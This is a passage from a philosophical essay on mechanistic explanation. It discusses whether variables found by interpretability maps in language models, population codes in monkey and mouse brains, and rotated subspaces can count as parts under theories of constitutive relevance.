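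A rotation cannot do this with these numbers. The best rotation swaps along the line halfway between the two axes, which raises number only from −2 to −1 and leaves the verb singular. The more general linear map succeeds because it can stretch as well as turn. However, Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. Unlike the idle neurons of the previous section, this example would pass a check for unnatural activity, because (1, 2) is the model's own state for "the women".

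Sutter and colleagues tested real models with a map that rotates the layer and then applies a general linear map to just two of the new coordinates. In a one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, this made gender control the number of the verb far more effectively than a rotation alone, although nobody would seriously propose such a rule. Their other case is more worrying because it concerns the variable for carrying a one in two-digit addition, which researchers had considered a plausible part of how models add. Ordinary DAS had failed to isolate this variable in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

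Two further tests suggest that this result does not show how Llama adds. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two-dimensional subspace, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1. A model can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not use the subspace to add. They also moved prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry lay in different places, but within a region where the answer stayed the same. Only moves in a perpendicular direction added or subtracted 10. By contrast, when the variable was whether the subject is singular or plural, which the model does use, singular and plural inputs each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

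The same map could also make the carry direction change the answer by amounts other than 10. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that its specific job is to carry a one.

### Simplicity, readability and new inputs

If neither invertibility nor linearity is the right restriction, one might prefer the simplest map. The lookup table for the 20-degree network has 16 entries, and a table for 1,000 inputs and one variable would have a million. Such a map takes longer to describe than the answers it is supposed to explain. In the Pythia results, simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned, which also suggests that a map's complexity is informative.

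But researchers have not agreed on how much added accuracy justifies a more complex map. They may have to choose between a rotation with 90 percent IIA and a curved map with 99 percent, and Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to choose. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who trained probes faced the same choice years earlier. Besides control tasks, they proposed limiting the length of a probe's description and plotting accuracy against complexity, but they did not settle how powerful a probe should be. A fixed preference for simple maps would also count against the onion code for being complicated, even though that complexity comes from the network.

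A less arbitrary standard is whether later layers can read the variable. If a quantity lies along a direction, a neuron can extract it in a single step by taking a weighted sum. Neuroscientists often use linear decoding for a similar reason, as a rough guide to what other brain areas could easily extract. Linear codes should therefore be common, but they aren't required, since later layers can read a curved code through several non-linear steps. But the gender coordinate in the grammar example is readable, and the verb still doesn't depend on it. Researchers therefore also have to show that later layers do read the variable when the network is working normally, as the deletion test tries to do.

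Generalization is the most promising of the substitutes, since it separated the trained Pythia model from the untrained one when flexible maps had made them look alike. It also explains what is wrong with a lookup table, which has no entry for unlisted inputs. Geiger and colleagues connect generalization with the network's own workings. If a map's vehicles are native to how the system operates, new inputs should put them into the right states, but this is unlikely if the vehicles depend on an elaborate translation. Huang and colleagues' work on unfamiliar inputs suggests that variables found with linear maps can meet this standard.

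However, the new inputs should differ from the old ones in a way that matters to one explanation and not to the other. The false grammar rule worked even on sentences that Sutter and colleagues had kept out of the search, because every sentence about a woman supplied the same gender signal. For the carry variable, a harder test could use sums in which the ones digits add up to more than 9 but the model has learned to handle the carry differently, or longer numbers in which a carry passes through several columns. A variable that does the carrying should behave predictably in these cases, while a direction that merely adds 10 to a two-digit answer need not.

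## Population activity in brains and the search for vehicles

Neuroscientists also have to decide whether the parts they are looking for are neurons or patterns over neurons. They usually record only a small fraction of an area's cells and know little about how those cells connect, so they have less evidence than researchers who study artificial networks. But brain cells have definite places in the tissue, so neuroscientists can check whether the cells that carry different variables are in separate places.

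### Mixed selectivity and population states

A neuron is selective for a variable if its firing rate changes with that variable. Many neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of several variables. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 + 4*m* + 4*c* spikes per second, where *m* is the strength of rightward motion on a screen and *c* is the strength of a red signal. A rate of 14 could mean that *m* is 1 and *c* is 0, or the reverse. If another neuron fires at 10 + 4*m* − 4*c*, the two rates together determine both *m* and *c*, because their sum depends only on motion and their difference only on colour.

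Neuroscientists treat the firing rates of a whole population as a point in a space, like the activation vector of a layer in an artificial neural network. The point moves as the rates change, but it usually stays within a small region, called the neural manifold, because the neurons' activity is correlated. A manifold may be a flat subspace or a curved shape such as a ring.

Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, distinguish the geometry of population activity from its modularity. Geometry is the arrangement of activity patterns as points in a space with one axis per neuron, and rotating the axes doesn't change it. Modularity is the extent to which neurons fall into groups with similar responses, and it depends on the neuron axes. A population with mixed selectivity can still be modular, since it could contain two groups of neurons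 that each mix the variables in their own way. Researchers have to look for such groups in the data.

### A decision about motion or colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two monkeys to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour of a field of moving dots. A cue indicated which to judge, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets, so the same dots could require different answers depending on the cue.

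The recordings came from in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. They comprised 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each combined several neurons. Some of these units responded to only one task variable, but they lay on a continuum with units that responded to nearly every combination of choice, motion, colour and context.

To separate the variables, Mante and colleagues kept the 12 strongest principal components of the population's activity and used regression to find the pattern across neurons that went with each variable. They then made the four patterns into perpendicular axes. While a monkey watched the dots, the population state moved gradually along the choice axis, and its path bulged outward along the motion and colour axes, even when the cue had made one of these irrelevant. Strong irrelevant motion pushed the state further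 along the motion axis than moderate relevant motion did, but it hardly affected the monkey's choice. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that the brain filters out irrelevant signals before they reach the prefrontal cortex.

Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on a similar task and analysed it to find out how the same signal could matter in one context but not in the other. In each context the network had a line attractor, a row of states to which nearby activity returns and where it stays when the input stops. The position of the activity along the row records the evidence so far.

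Two coordinates, position along the line and distance from it, are enough to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a brief pulse of motion moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in both contexts. When the pulse ends, the state slides back to the line along a path that depends on the context. If motion is relevant, the state slides to (2, 0), so the pulse counts towards the choice. If colour is relevant, it slides back to (0, 0), and the pulse has no lasting effect. Mante and colleagues call the direction perpendicular to the slide the selection vector. Here it is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. Multiplying the pulse by this vector entry by entry and adding the products gives the lasting effect, which is 1 + 1 = 2 in the motion context and 1 − 1 = 0 in the colour context.

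The experiment gives no evidence for spatially separate parts. Units at every recording site seemed to contribute to the signals, and the variables could be distinguished only as directions in the population's activity. In one monkey, the patterns for colour and choice were too similar for the analysis to separate even this way.

The line attractor is also a feature of the artificial network, and nobody observed it directly in the monkeys. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to prefrontal responses and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. Context changes how the prefrontal population acts on itself in one mechanism and subtly changes the population's inputs in the other. If the inputs change, some of the selection happens outside the recorded population,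 and a mechanist could localize it there.

### Shea's vehicles and Burnston's objection

Burnston, who earlier defended decomposition relative to context, used this experiment to argue against a widespread view of representational vehicles, the physical states that carry contents. The main target was Nicholas Shea, who had proposed in *Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems* (2007) that the vehicles in some artificial networks are clusters of points in a hidden layer's activation space. On his account, two clusters are different vehicles even though the same neurons produce both.

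Shea's 2018 book ties vehicles to algorithms. On this account, a system has a task function if it robustly produces an outcome that natural selection, learning or a designer's intentions have favoured. The system represents the world if it produces that outcome by an algorithm, using internal states that stand in useful relations to the environment, such as correlation, and interact as the algorithm requires. Shea regards this as realism about vehicles, because there is a fact about which of the many possible algorithms the system uses.

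In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston accepts much of this but rejects what he calls algorithmic homuncularism, which he takes to have two commitments. The first, injective mapping, is that the content at each stage of the algorithm has its own physical part. The second, causal isomorphism, is that each step of the algorithm corresponds to a causal relation between those parts. For the monkeys' task, a homuncularist might expect separate parts to carry the motion, the colour and the context, and all three to act on a fourth part that carries the choice.

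Shea had discussed the same experiment and divided the population differently. Burnston reports that Shea posits one vehicle for context and another that varies in two dimensions, motion and colour. On Shea's account, the system turns these inputs into a one-dimensional signal that drives the choice. Burnston objects that this division is arbitrary, because one could equally well count motion and colour as two vehicles, or combine them with context into one three-dimensional vehicle.

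Shea's answer to this objection, given in the book, is that treating context and input as a single vehicle would be less explanatory because it would hide how the system performs the task. Burnston replies that this pragmatic reason supports only "algorithmic coherence", meaning that elements of the activity correlate with the contents in an algorithm. Shea also allows some indeterminacy about what a vehicle represents, but Burnston objects to the earlier step of dividing the activity into vehicles.

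Burnston has a good case against spatial division, but the recordings support it more than the method of analysis does. He stresses that principal components are computed from the whole population, so every trial is a position in a space to which all the cells contribute. That would also be true if motion and colour had entirely separate cells, because the analysis would still start from all the data. The continuum of mixed responses in the recordings is much better evidence.

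His case against temporal division is weaker. He argues that every population state has a position on all the task axes, so one content is never present while another is absent. But a position near zero may mean that the signal is currently absent. In the recordings, the motion and colour signals faded by the time the dots disappeared, while the choice signal remained. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found that the representations change from an early phase of steady accumulation to a later phase in which the activity rotates. Someone who locates vehicles in subspaces could therefore keep a version of both commitments, with motion and choice on different axes and the motion signal coming before its lasting effect on the choice.

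Burnston also discusses how monkeys choose between rewards. In one model, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex represent the value of each option, and other cells then compute the value of the chosen one. Laurence Hunt and colleagues found that how quickly activity built up across the population explained the apparent signal for chosen value. Erin Rich and Jonathan Wallis found that the population switched back and forth between representing the values of the two options, and did so more often when the values were close. These results are evidence against the existence of a separate group of cells that compares the values at a fixed stage. But the switching suggests that the same cells carry different contents at different times, which is a kind of temporal separation.

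A homuncularist could instead treat the whole prefrontal population as a single part that exchanges signals with other brain areas. Burnston answers that mixed selectivity is also common in perceptual and subcortical areas, so their contents may be no easier to separate. Treating the population as a single part would also leave the most interesting processing inside a step that the algorithm doesn't explain.

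Burnston nevertheless thinks that vehicles are real. He proposes that a neural system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each content has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics, and those effects enable the system to perform its task. Motion and colour meet this condition because they push the population state in different directions, and the context determines which of them affects the choice. Their vehicles can share every neuron and still be distinct. Because the proposal refers to the task, it also gives a principled reason to prefer these variables to arbitrary mixtures of them, which helps with the sixth condition on the checklist for parts. However, the experimenters varied the dots on the screen, not the patterns in the brain, so a pattern could follow the dots without contributing to the choice, like the idle neuron in the three-neuron network.

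### Whether population variables explain or redescribe

Silberstein and Chemero took failures of localization in systems neuroscience as a sign that some of its explanations are not mechanistic. *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations*, an abstract for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues that such explanations can still be causal. Its author accepts that decomposition and localization fail for populations with mixed selectivity, and relies instead on James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation. On this theory, a variable is a cause, or difference-maker, if changing it while holding other relevant variables fixed would change the outcome. The test applies both to a single neuron's firing rate and to a population's position along an axis.

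According to the abstract, a fair test of whether a variable is a cause should not hold fixed whatever physically makes up that variable. Temperature makes a difference to whether a balloon expands, even though nobody can warm a gas while holding the motion of its molecules fixed. Likewise, the fact that nobody can change a population's state while holding every neuron fixed does not show that the neurons do all the causal work. Population variables may even be the better causes to cite, because they can stay the same across animals and when individual neurons change.

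The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has raised a different worry, which the abstract also addresses. If the population performs the computation, then describing the population's path may only redescribe the computation. For example, "the state moved along the choice axis" may be a geometrical way of saying that the population accumulated evidence. In *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) similarly hold that manifolds are only descriptive until researchers connect them to causal mechanisms.

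The reply in the abstract is that experimenters can change the computation by changing specific features of the population's activity, and can also change the activity by changing the computation. The abstract compares this to Craver's mutual manipulability. If experimenters can do both, population variables are more than a redescription. In the work on the monkeys' decisions, though, experimenters intervened directly on the dynamics only in the artificial network. Something can also make a difference to a process without being part of the mechanism, as adrenaline affects the heartbeat but is not part of the heart.

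### Learning within and outside the usual patterns

In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues tested whether a manifold predicts what a brain can easily do. Two monkeys controlled a cursor through electrodes in the motor cortex. Each day, a computer found the ten dimensions that best described how 85 to 91 neural units varied together, and converted the activity in those dimensions into the cursor's velocity. After the monkey had used this mapping for a while, the experimenters changed it and gave the monkey 400 or 600 trials to adjust.

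Two neurons whose firing rates always rise and fall together illustrate the two kinds of change. Suppose the cursor goes up when both fire more. If the experimenters reverse the mapping, which is a change within the manifold, the monkey can use the same patterns for opposite movements. If the cursor instead depends on the difference between the two rates, the monkey must make one rise while the other falls, a pattern outside the manifold. In the experiment, a change within the manifold shuffled the ten dimensions before the computer converted them into movement, and a change outside it shuffled the neural units.

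Sadtler and colleagues analysed 42 sessions with changes within the manifold and 54 with changes outside it. The monkeys regained good control after most changes within the manifold but generally stayed impaired after changes outside it. The two kinds of change initially disrupted performance equally and required similar changes in the tuning of individual units, so neither factor explains the difference. A few changes outside the manifold were easy to learn, perhaps because ten dimensions did not capture every pattern the neurons could already produce.

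The result answers part of the redescription worry, because the experimenters estimated the manifold before using it to predict learning. But it doesn't identify ten parts or assign the dimensions to separate places in the motor cortex. The monkeys could learn to use the dimensions in new ways, so the experiment supports the ten-dimensional subspace as a whole without favoring any set of axes within it. The constraint may not be permanent, since Sadtler and colleagues tested learning over hours and suggest that practice over several days might expand or turn the manifold.

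### Pushing activity along a line attractor

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, intervened directly on neurons in a part of the mouse hypothalamus that contributes to aggression. The microscope they used requires mice to keep their heads still, so the mice could not fight, but many of the same neurons are active when mice watch others fight. The researchers fitted a model to recordings of these neurons made while mice watched fights. The model had a slow dimension, along which activity built up and persisted, and a fast dimension, along which it soon died away. The slow dimension formed an approximate line attractor.

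After removing the fighting mice, the experimenters used light to activate the five neurons that contributed most to one of the dimensions. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

| Neurons activated | Effect on the population |
|---|---|
| Five from the slow dimension (8 mice) | Activity rose further with successive pulses, up to the third, and decayed slowly |
| Five from the fast dimension (7 mice) | Activity left the line during each pulse and then returned close to where it had been |
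| Slow-dimension neurons, then fast-dimension neurons | Activity returned to its new position on the line, not to the starting point |
| Randomly chosen neurons outside both dimensions | No movement along either dimension |

The return to the new position is strong evidence for a line attractor, because a system with one resting state would have returned to its starting point. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar result in female mice, in which activity returned to the nearest stable point on the line after brief inhibition of the same region.

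Vinograd and colleagues also activated single neurons. About 36 percent of the effects between slow-dimension neurons were stronger than any effect of a slow-dimension neuron on a fast-dimension neuron. In eight mice, the strength of the connections between slow-dimension neurons accounted for 87 percent of the variation in how slowly activity decayed. The experiment therefore links the population's behaviour to particular neurons and their interactions. A simulated network with dense connections and slow chemical signalling reproduced the build-up.

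This is better evidence for distinct parts than the prefrontal recordings provide, but the parts are sets of cells, not regions. The neurons for the two dimensions were not spatially clustered, so a mechanist could list them but could not draw a boundary around each set. The intervention was also less exact than a swap in distributed alignment search, since the experimenters activated five cells and relied on the network to spread the activity. The pulses changed the neural dynamics but caused no obvious change in the restrained mice's behaviour. The experiment shows that the pattern affects hypothalamic activity, but it does not test whether moving along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

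### When the parts lie apart

The fruit fly's sense of direction is the clearest case of spatial separation that Langdon and colleagues discuss. The fly's brain contains a ring of neurons, and a small "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. If experimenters use light to create a second bump, the first one disappears. Neuroscientists have also traced the connections and found the cells that push the bump clockwise or anticlockwise, much as theorists had predicted more than 20 years earlier. The mechanism therefore has parts that are in different places and perform different operations.

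When researchers plot the joint activity of the cells that track a mouse's direction, the points lie on a ring, although the cells themselves are scattered and show no known circular arrangement. Activity in the fruit fly's direction cells has the same basic shape, but the branches of those cells are also physically arranged in a ring. Finding a ring in the activity therefore does not reveal whether the parts have a matching layout in the tissue. It does not reveal the connections either, because several different circuits can produce such a ring.

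Theorists have shown how connections could produce low-dimensional activity without a separate place for each variable. Suppose the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is *m*<sub>i</sub>*n*<sub>j</sub>. If the neurons fire at rates *r*<sub>j</sub>, then neuron *i* receives

Σ<sub>j</sub> *m*<sub>i</sub>*n*<sub>j</sub>*r*<sub>j</sub> = *m*<sub>i</sub>κ, where κ = Σ<sub>j</sub> *n*<sub>j</sub>*r*<sub>j</sub>.

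Every neuron receives the same number κ, multiplied by its own *m*<sub>i</sub>. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million connections, but in this rank-one network they influence activity only through κ, which depends on all the neurons. Adding more products of this kind gives a higher rank and more such numbers, called latent variables. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2021), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, describe the resulting network as behaving like a small circuit of interacting latent variables. A diagram of this circuit can have a node for each variable, even though no node corresponds to a separate group of neurons.

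Distinct groups may still be necessary for some computations. Beiran and colleagues showed that a network whose neurons all belong to one statistical population can produce only a restricted range of dynamics. With enough populations, a network of rank *R* can approximate any *R*-dimensional dynamical system. Two networks with the same number of latent variables can therefore differ in what they can compute if one has more populations. The neurons' patterns of connection define these populations, and the members of each can be scattered among the others.

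## Whether constitution requires a location

The experiments on monkeys and mice identified variables that affect what a population of neurons does, even though the cells that carry each variable are scattered among other cells. Whether such a variable can help make up a behaviour, rather than merely cause it, depends on what constitution requires. Philosophers have proposed several definitions since 2007, and only some include a condition about location. A distributed variable can satisfy the definitions with this condition more easily than one might expect.

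### Craver's three conditions

A roundworm backs away when someone taps it on the head. In between, a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML fires, and its signal passes through other neurons to the muscles. Craver wanted to know what makes the firing part of how the worm backs away, and not just something that happens in the worm at the same time. In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed that the activity of a component X is constitutively relevant to the behaviour of a system S if:

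1. X is part of S.
2. Some change to X's activity changes S's behaviour.
3. Some change to S's behaviour changes X's activity.

Mutual manipulability requires that changing a part can change the behavior of the whole, and that changing the behavior of the whole can change the part, under the conditions relevant to the explanation. Neuroscientists test the first requirement by silencing or stimulating the neuron ALML and watching the worm, and the second by tapping the worm and recording from ALML.

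Constitution can require a location only through the condition that X is part of S. The manipulation conditions are about what changes when something else changes, and they would make just as much sense if neither thing had a location. Mechanists usually understand "part" spatially. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) treat it as an uncontroversial feature of constitution that constituents are parts of the whole in space and time. Baumgartner and Casini explain that one thing is part of another in this sense if the region of space and time it occupies lies within the region the other occupies.

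Craver presented the three conditions as sufficient for constitutive relevance. If they are only sufficient, something without a location could still be a constituent, and deciding would require other evidence. Baumgartner and Casini argue that Craver also treats them as necessary. For example, blood flow in the brain increases during mental tasks, but Craver excludes the increase from the mechanism because people could perform the tasks without it. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) reply that a part is irrelevant only if manipulating it does not change the phenomenon and manipulating the phenomenon does not change it. By that rule, the relevance of blood flow would remain undecided, since performing a task changes it.

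### A rotated axis under the manipulation conditions

In the 20-degree network, the rotated coordinates equal the two inputs. When the second input is 1, changing the first coordinate from 0 to 1 changes the answer from "false" to "true", so a change to the component changes the behaviour. Changing the first input has the same effect on the answer and also changes the coordinate. The rotated axis therefore meets both manipulation conditions.

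Each neuron also meets the conditions for mutual manipulability. For instance, if both inputs are 1 and an experimenter sets neuron 1 to the value it has when both are 0, the answer changes to "false". Almost every line through the origin meets the conditions too, even if the experimenter only swaps values between the four possible inputs. The exceptions are within about six degrees of the line along which one neuron's activity rises as much as the other's falls. Moving along that line doesn't change the sum of the two activities, and the output depends only on that sum. We therefore cannot use mutual manipulability to determine which lines in a layer are its parts.

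### Why nobody can intervene on the phenomenon alone

Craver took his notion of intervention from Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention on X to test its effect on Y can affect Y only by changing X. Otherwise, a side effect of the experiment might have changed Y.

Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that no such intervention on a phenomenon is possible. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. During the folding, certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. These events make up the folding, so nothing can change the folding without changing at least one of them. A touch is a common cause of the folding and the cellular events, rather than a cause of the folding that then affects the cells, and the same is true of anything else that makes the leaves fold. If Craver's conditions are necessary and the interventions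 must be ideal, no phenomenon has any constituents.

The philosopher Bert Leuridan avoids this result by treating constitution as a kind of causation, but then a whole and its parts cause each other at the same time. Woodward instead loosened the definition of an intervention in 2011 to let an intervention on something also directly affect whatever that thing non-causally depends on. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that this version, too, makes wholes and parts cause each other. They therefore require that a change in a cause can come strictly before the change in its effect, which does not happen between a whole and its constituents.

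This makes the account consistent but leaves a problem about evidence. If every experiment on the mimosa affects the folding and the cells separately, the two will change together whether or not the cells constitute the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter recommend looking for a cause that changes the folding without changing the cells. If researchers keep failing to find one, the best explanation is that the cells constitute the folding. In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, Kistler (2025) accepts that mutual manipulability is impossible on Woodward's requirements and examines two proposals to replace it.

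Baumgartner and Casini's replacement, the No De-Coupling theory, uses this failure to define constitution. A phenomenon's constituents belong to a set of its spatiotemporal parts, and every cause of the phenomenon also affects at least one member of that set. The set must contain no parts that are unnecessary for meeting this condition, and the condition must still hold no matter how many further causes researchers consider.

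Suppose the phenomenon in the 20-degree network is that the two neurons' activities sum to more than 1.8. Anything that changes whether the sum exceeds 1.8 must change the activity of at least one neuron, and must also change at least one of the two rotated coordinates. Both members of each pair are needed, because changing either one alone can change whether the sum exceeds 1.8. A third set has only one member, the position along the line halfway between the neurons' axes, which is the sum on a different scale. All three sets meet the theory's causal conditions.

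The theory's requirement of spatiotemporal parthood does not distinguish between them. Activity along a rotated axis takes place where the two neurons are, which is within the network. The theory therefore requires each constituent to have a location, but several constituents can share the same one.

### Causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues give up the idea that experimenters intervene on the phenomenon as a whole. They redescribe the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input, the tap, to an output, the worm's retreat. Someone who taps the worm and records from ALML acts on the start of the process and measures something in the middle. Being constitutively relevant then means lying causally between the input and the output, an idea Harinen (2014) had developed in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*.

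Craver and colleagues propose four results that are jointly sufficient to establish that a component helps constitute a process. Silencing the component during the process must prevent or alter the output, and stimulating it must produce the output. The component must also be active when the process runs normally. Finally, the activity in the silencing and stimulation experiments must be of the same kind as in the normal process, and of overlapping strength. For example, brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the neuron ALML fire faster. Extremely fast firing can kill the neuron, but brushing never makes it fire fast enough to do so.

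The matching requirement makes a difference in the 20-degree network. In the table, "true" is the output, and the values are the sums of the two activities after each experiment. To stimulate a candidate, the experimenter starts with one input at 0 and sets the candidate to the value it normally has when both inputs are 1.

| Candidate | Normal value when both inputs are 1 | Sum after silencing it, both inputs 1 | Sum after stimulating it, one input 0 |
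|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 (false) | 1.54 (false) |
| Neuron 2 | 1.28 | 0.60 (false) | 2.22 (true) |
| Rotated axis 1 | 1 | 0.60 (false) | 1.88 (true) |
| Rotated axis 2 | 1 | 1.28 (false) | 1.88 (true) |
| Line halfway between the neurons | 1.33 | 0 (false) | 1.88 (true) |

When the first input is 0 and the second is 1, the experimenter can use neuron 1 to produce "true" only by raising its value above 0.86. Its value in a normal "true" run is 0.60, so on a strict reading it fails the matching requirement. Both rotated axes pass, but so do neuron 2 and every line between about 14 and 113 degrees from neuron 1's axis, so passing does not show that the rotated axes are the network's real parts. Neuron 1 could still be a constituent, because Craver and colleagues do not treat the four results as necessary. For instance, removing one kidney may have no noticeable effect because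 the other compensates, but both help to regulate the blood.

The experiments can also mislead if researchers run them under different background conditions. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case in which the input affects the component only in one context, and the component affects the output only in others. Each experiment succeeds in some context, although the input never influences the output through the component. Researchers can rule this out by keeping the context fixed, blocking the other routes, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. The same problem can arise with a language model if researchers read a variable from one kind of prompt and swap it in another.

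Craver and colleagues drop the condition that X is part of S, so this account does not require spatial parthood. They count this as a side benefit and point out that some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank or the scattering of light that makes the sky blue, are not contained in any definite object.

Baumgartner and Casini reply that the condition was useful. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that connects the pedals. The bicycle won't move without the bracket, but pedalling doesn't change it, so it isn't an intermediate step between pedalling and moving. Craver and colleagues nevertheless count it as a constituent. But if something that pedalling doesn't change can be a constituent, it is hard to exclude gravity, which also affects how the bicycle moves. Craver's original account could exclude gravity because gravity is not part of the bicycle.

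A network raises the same problem. The threshold of 1.8 is the same for every input, and so is the electricity that powers the computer. We would probably count the threshold as part of how the network computes its answer, but not the electricity. The network's mathematical specification includes the threshold and not the electricity supply, so we can draw this line without relying on physical containment. The account needs a boundary around the system, but the boundary need not be spatial, and the constituents inside it need not each have a separate place.

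### Regularity accounts

Couch (2011), in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, objects that mutual manipulability describes how researchers find relevant parts, not what makes them relevant. Couch adapts the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. For example, a short circuit can burn down a house only in combination with other conditions, such as oxygen and something to burn. The short circuit is a necessary member of that combination, but a different combination, perhaps with a fallen lantern, could also have started the fire.

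Couch similarly defines a relevant part as "an insufficient but nonredundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient mechanism" for some capacity. If a structure has parts A, B, C and D but needs only A, B and C for the capacity, D is irrelevant. In the eye, for example, the light receptors are relevant to telling colours apart, but waste products floating past them are not. Couch's examples are physical parts, but the definition includes no condition about location.

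Harbecke (2014), in *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels*, gives a similar definition for kinds of event, but also requires that the constituents, taken together, occupy the same place and time as the phenomenon. Harbecke thinks it would be strange if the brain events that make up a rat's learning were all inside the rat while some of the learning took place outside it.

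However, Harbecke treats constituents as types of event that occur in regions of space and time, not as objects with their own locations. These regions are the only individuals in the framework. For example, Harbecke says that a region has the property of hosting an active receptor, rather than that the receptor is active. Likewise, the region containing a network's layer could have both the property that the first rotated coordinate is 1 and the property that the second is 0 at the same time. Harbecke's account therefore requires spatial parthood but allows several constituents to share exactly the same region.

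For neural networks, a regularity account also needs to cover the states that experimenters produce, in addition to those that occur in normal operation. In the 20-degree network, "true" goes with a value of 1 on both rotated axes, and neither value is enough alone. But in normal operation, neuron 1 has an activity of 0.60 only when both inputs are 1, so this value always occurs with "true", which would make neuron 2 redundant. By the same reasoning, neuron 2's value of 1.28 would make neuron 1 redundant. The mistake becomes clear only if we include experimental states, such as an activity of 0.60 in neuron 1 and 0.94 in neuron 2, for which the network answers "false".

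### Four views of a subspace

These accounts either require no location or allow several constituents to share one, so they leave open what a rotated subspace is. Two puzzles help compare the possible answers.

Both rotated axes in the 20-degree network involve the same two neurons, so they have the same location. But the axes meet only at the origin, so the only vector they share is the zero vector.

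The activation space of a layer of two neurons is a plane, which contains a line through the origin for every angle. Each line is a subspace, so if every subspace were a part, the layer would have infinitely many parts.

One could hold that a subspace is not a part, because parts occupy places. None of the philosophers discussed here defends this view of rotated subspaces, but one can reconstruct it from the spatial accounts of parthood, including Kaiser's requirement that the entities in a mechanism be material objects. It needs the premise that each part has a place of its own, which is stronger than Baumgartner and Casini's definition. Harbecke's remark that "mutual parthood implies identity" suggests a reason for the premise. If parthood is just spatial containment, two things that fill exactly the same region are parts of each other and so must be the same thing. The rotated axes cannot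 be the same thing, because an experimenter can change one coordinate without changing the other. On this view, neither axis is a part, and only the neurons and the layer are.

This answers both puzzles, but artificial neurons have no fixed physical place either, so strictly requiring one might rule them out as parts too. Someone who accepts a place in the wiring diagram instead can still count neurons as parts, but must describe a change in the first input as a separate change in each neuron. That is manageable for two neurons, but for a layer of thousands it gives a long list of changes with no account of what they have in common.

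Kästner and Crook explicitly include subspaces among a network's components, and Williams and colleagues allow a direction to carry a representation. Neither group defines a non-spatial kind of parthood, but the obvious definition is that a subspace is part of a larger space if all its vectors belong to that space. On this definition, the two rotated axes are separate parts because they share only the zero vector, even though they use the same neurons.

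The infinite number of subspaces is a bigger problem for this view. In the standard theory of parts, which Harbecke adopts, anything contained in a whole made of two parts must overlap at least one of them. A carpet in a flat with two rooms, for example, must lie at least partly in one of the rooms. This rule fails for lines in a plane. The two rotated axes together span the plane that contains neuron 1's axis, but neuron 1's axis meets each of them only at the origin. Subspaces behave like ordinary parts only if we choose one set of axes and ignore all subspaces that do not line up with it, and the geometry gives no reason to choose one set over another.

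We can instead treat the whole layer as the part, and its position along a subspace as one of its properties. This too is a reconstruction, although Harbecke's framework comes close to it. It also fits Craver's original conditions, which concern a component's activity. The layer is part of the network, and the change in its first coordinate meets both manipulation conditions.

A rolling ball shows how this view deals with the puzzles. A ball rolling north-east has a northward velocity and an eastward velocity. Both belong to the whole ball, but they are different, and a wall running from north to south can stop the eastward motion without stopping the northward one. We could also divide the velocity along any other pair of directions, but nobody would conclude that the ball has infinitely many parts.

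The rest of a network can make some directions in a layer important, much as the wall makes the eastward velocity important. In the 20-degree network, each input moves the layer's state along its own rotated axis, while the output depends on a third line, halfway between the neurons' axes. We need the rotated axes to explain how the layer keeps the inputs separate, but only the halfway line to explain what makes the network answer "true". Mechanists already accept that the parts of a mechanism depend on the phenomenon being explained, so it is not surprising that the relevant properties do too.

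The drawback is that researchers cannot assign the coordinates to located parts smaller than the layer, although they can say which operation depends on which coordinate. Bechtel and Richardson should accept this, since they allowed for mechanistic explanations without functional localization, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to divide the layer into smaller working parts.

Finally, one could ask whether a distributed representation makes a difference to the output without asking whether it is a part. Woodward's test for a cause, which is to change one variable while holding the others in a chosen set fixed, does not mention parts or places. Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, argues that variables between an input and an output are explanatory because they help us know when the input will continue to produce the output. They do this whether or not we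 call them components. Applying this argument to rotated subspaces is again a reconstruction, though the 2026 conference abstract on neural populations made a similar argument about brains.

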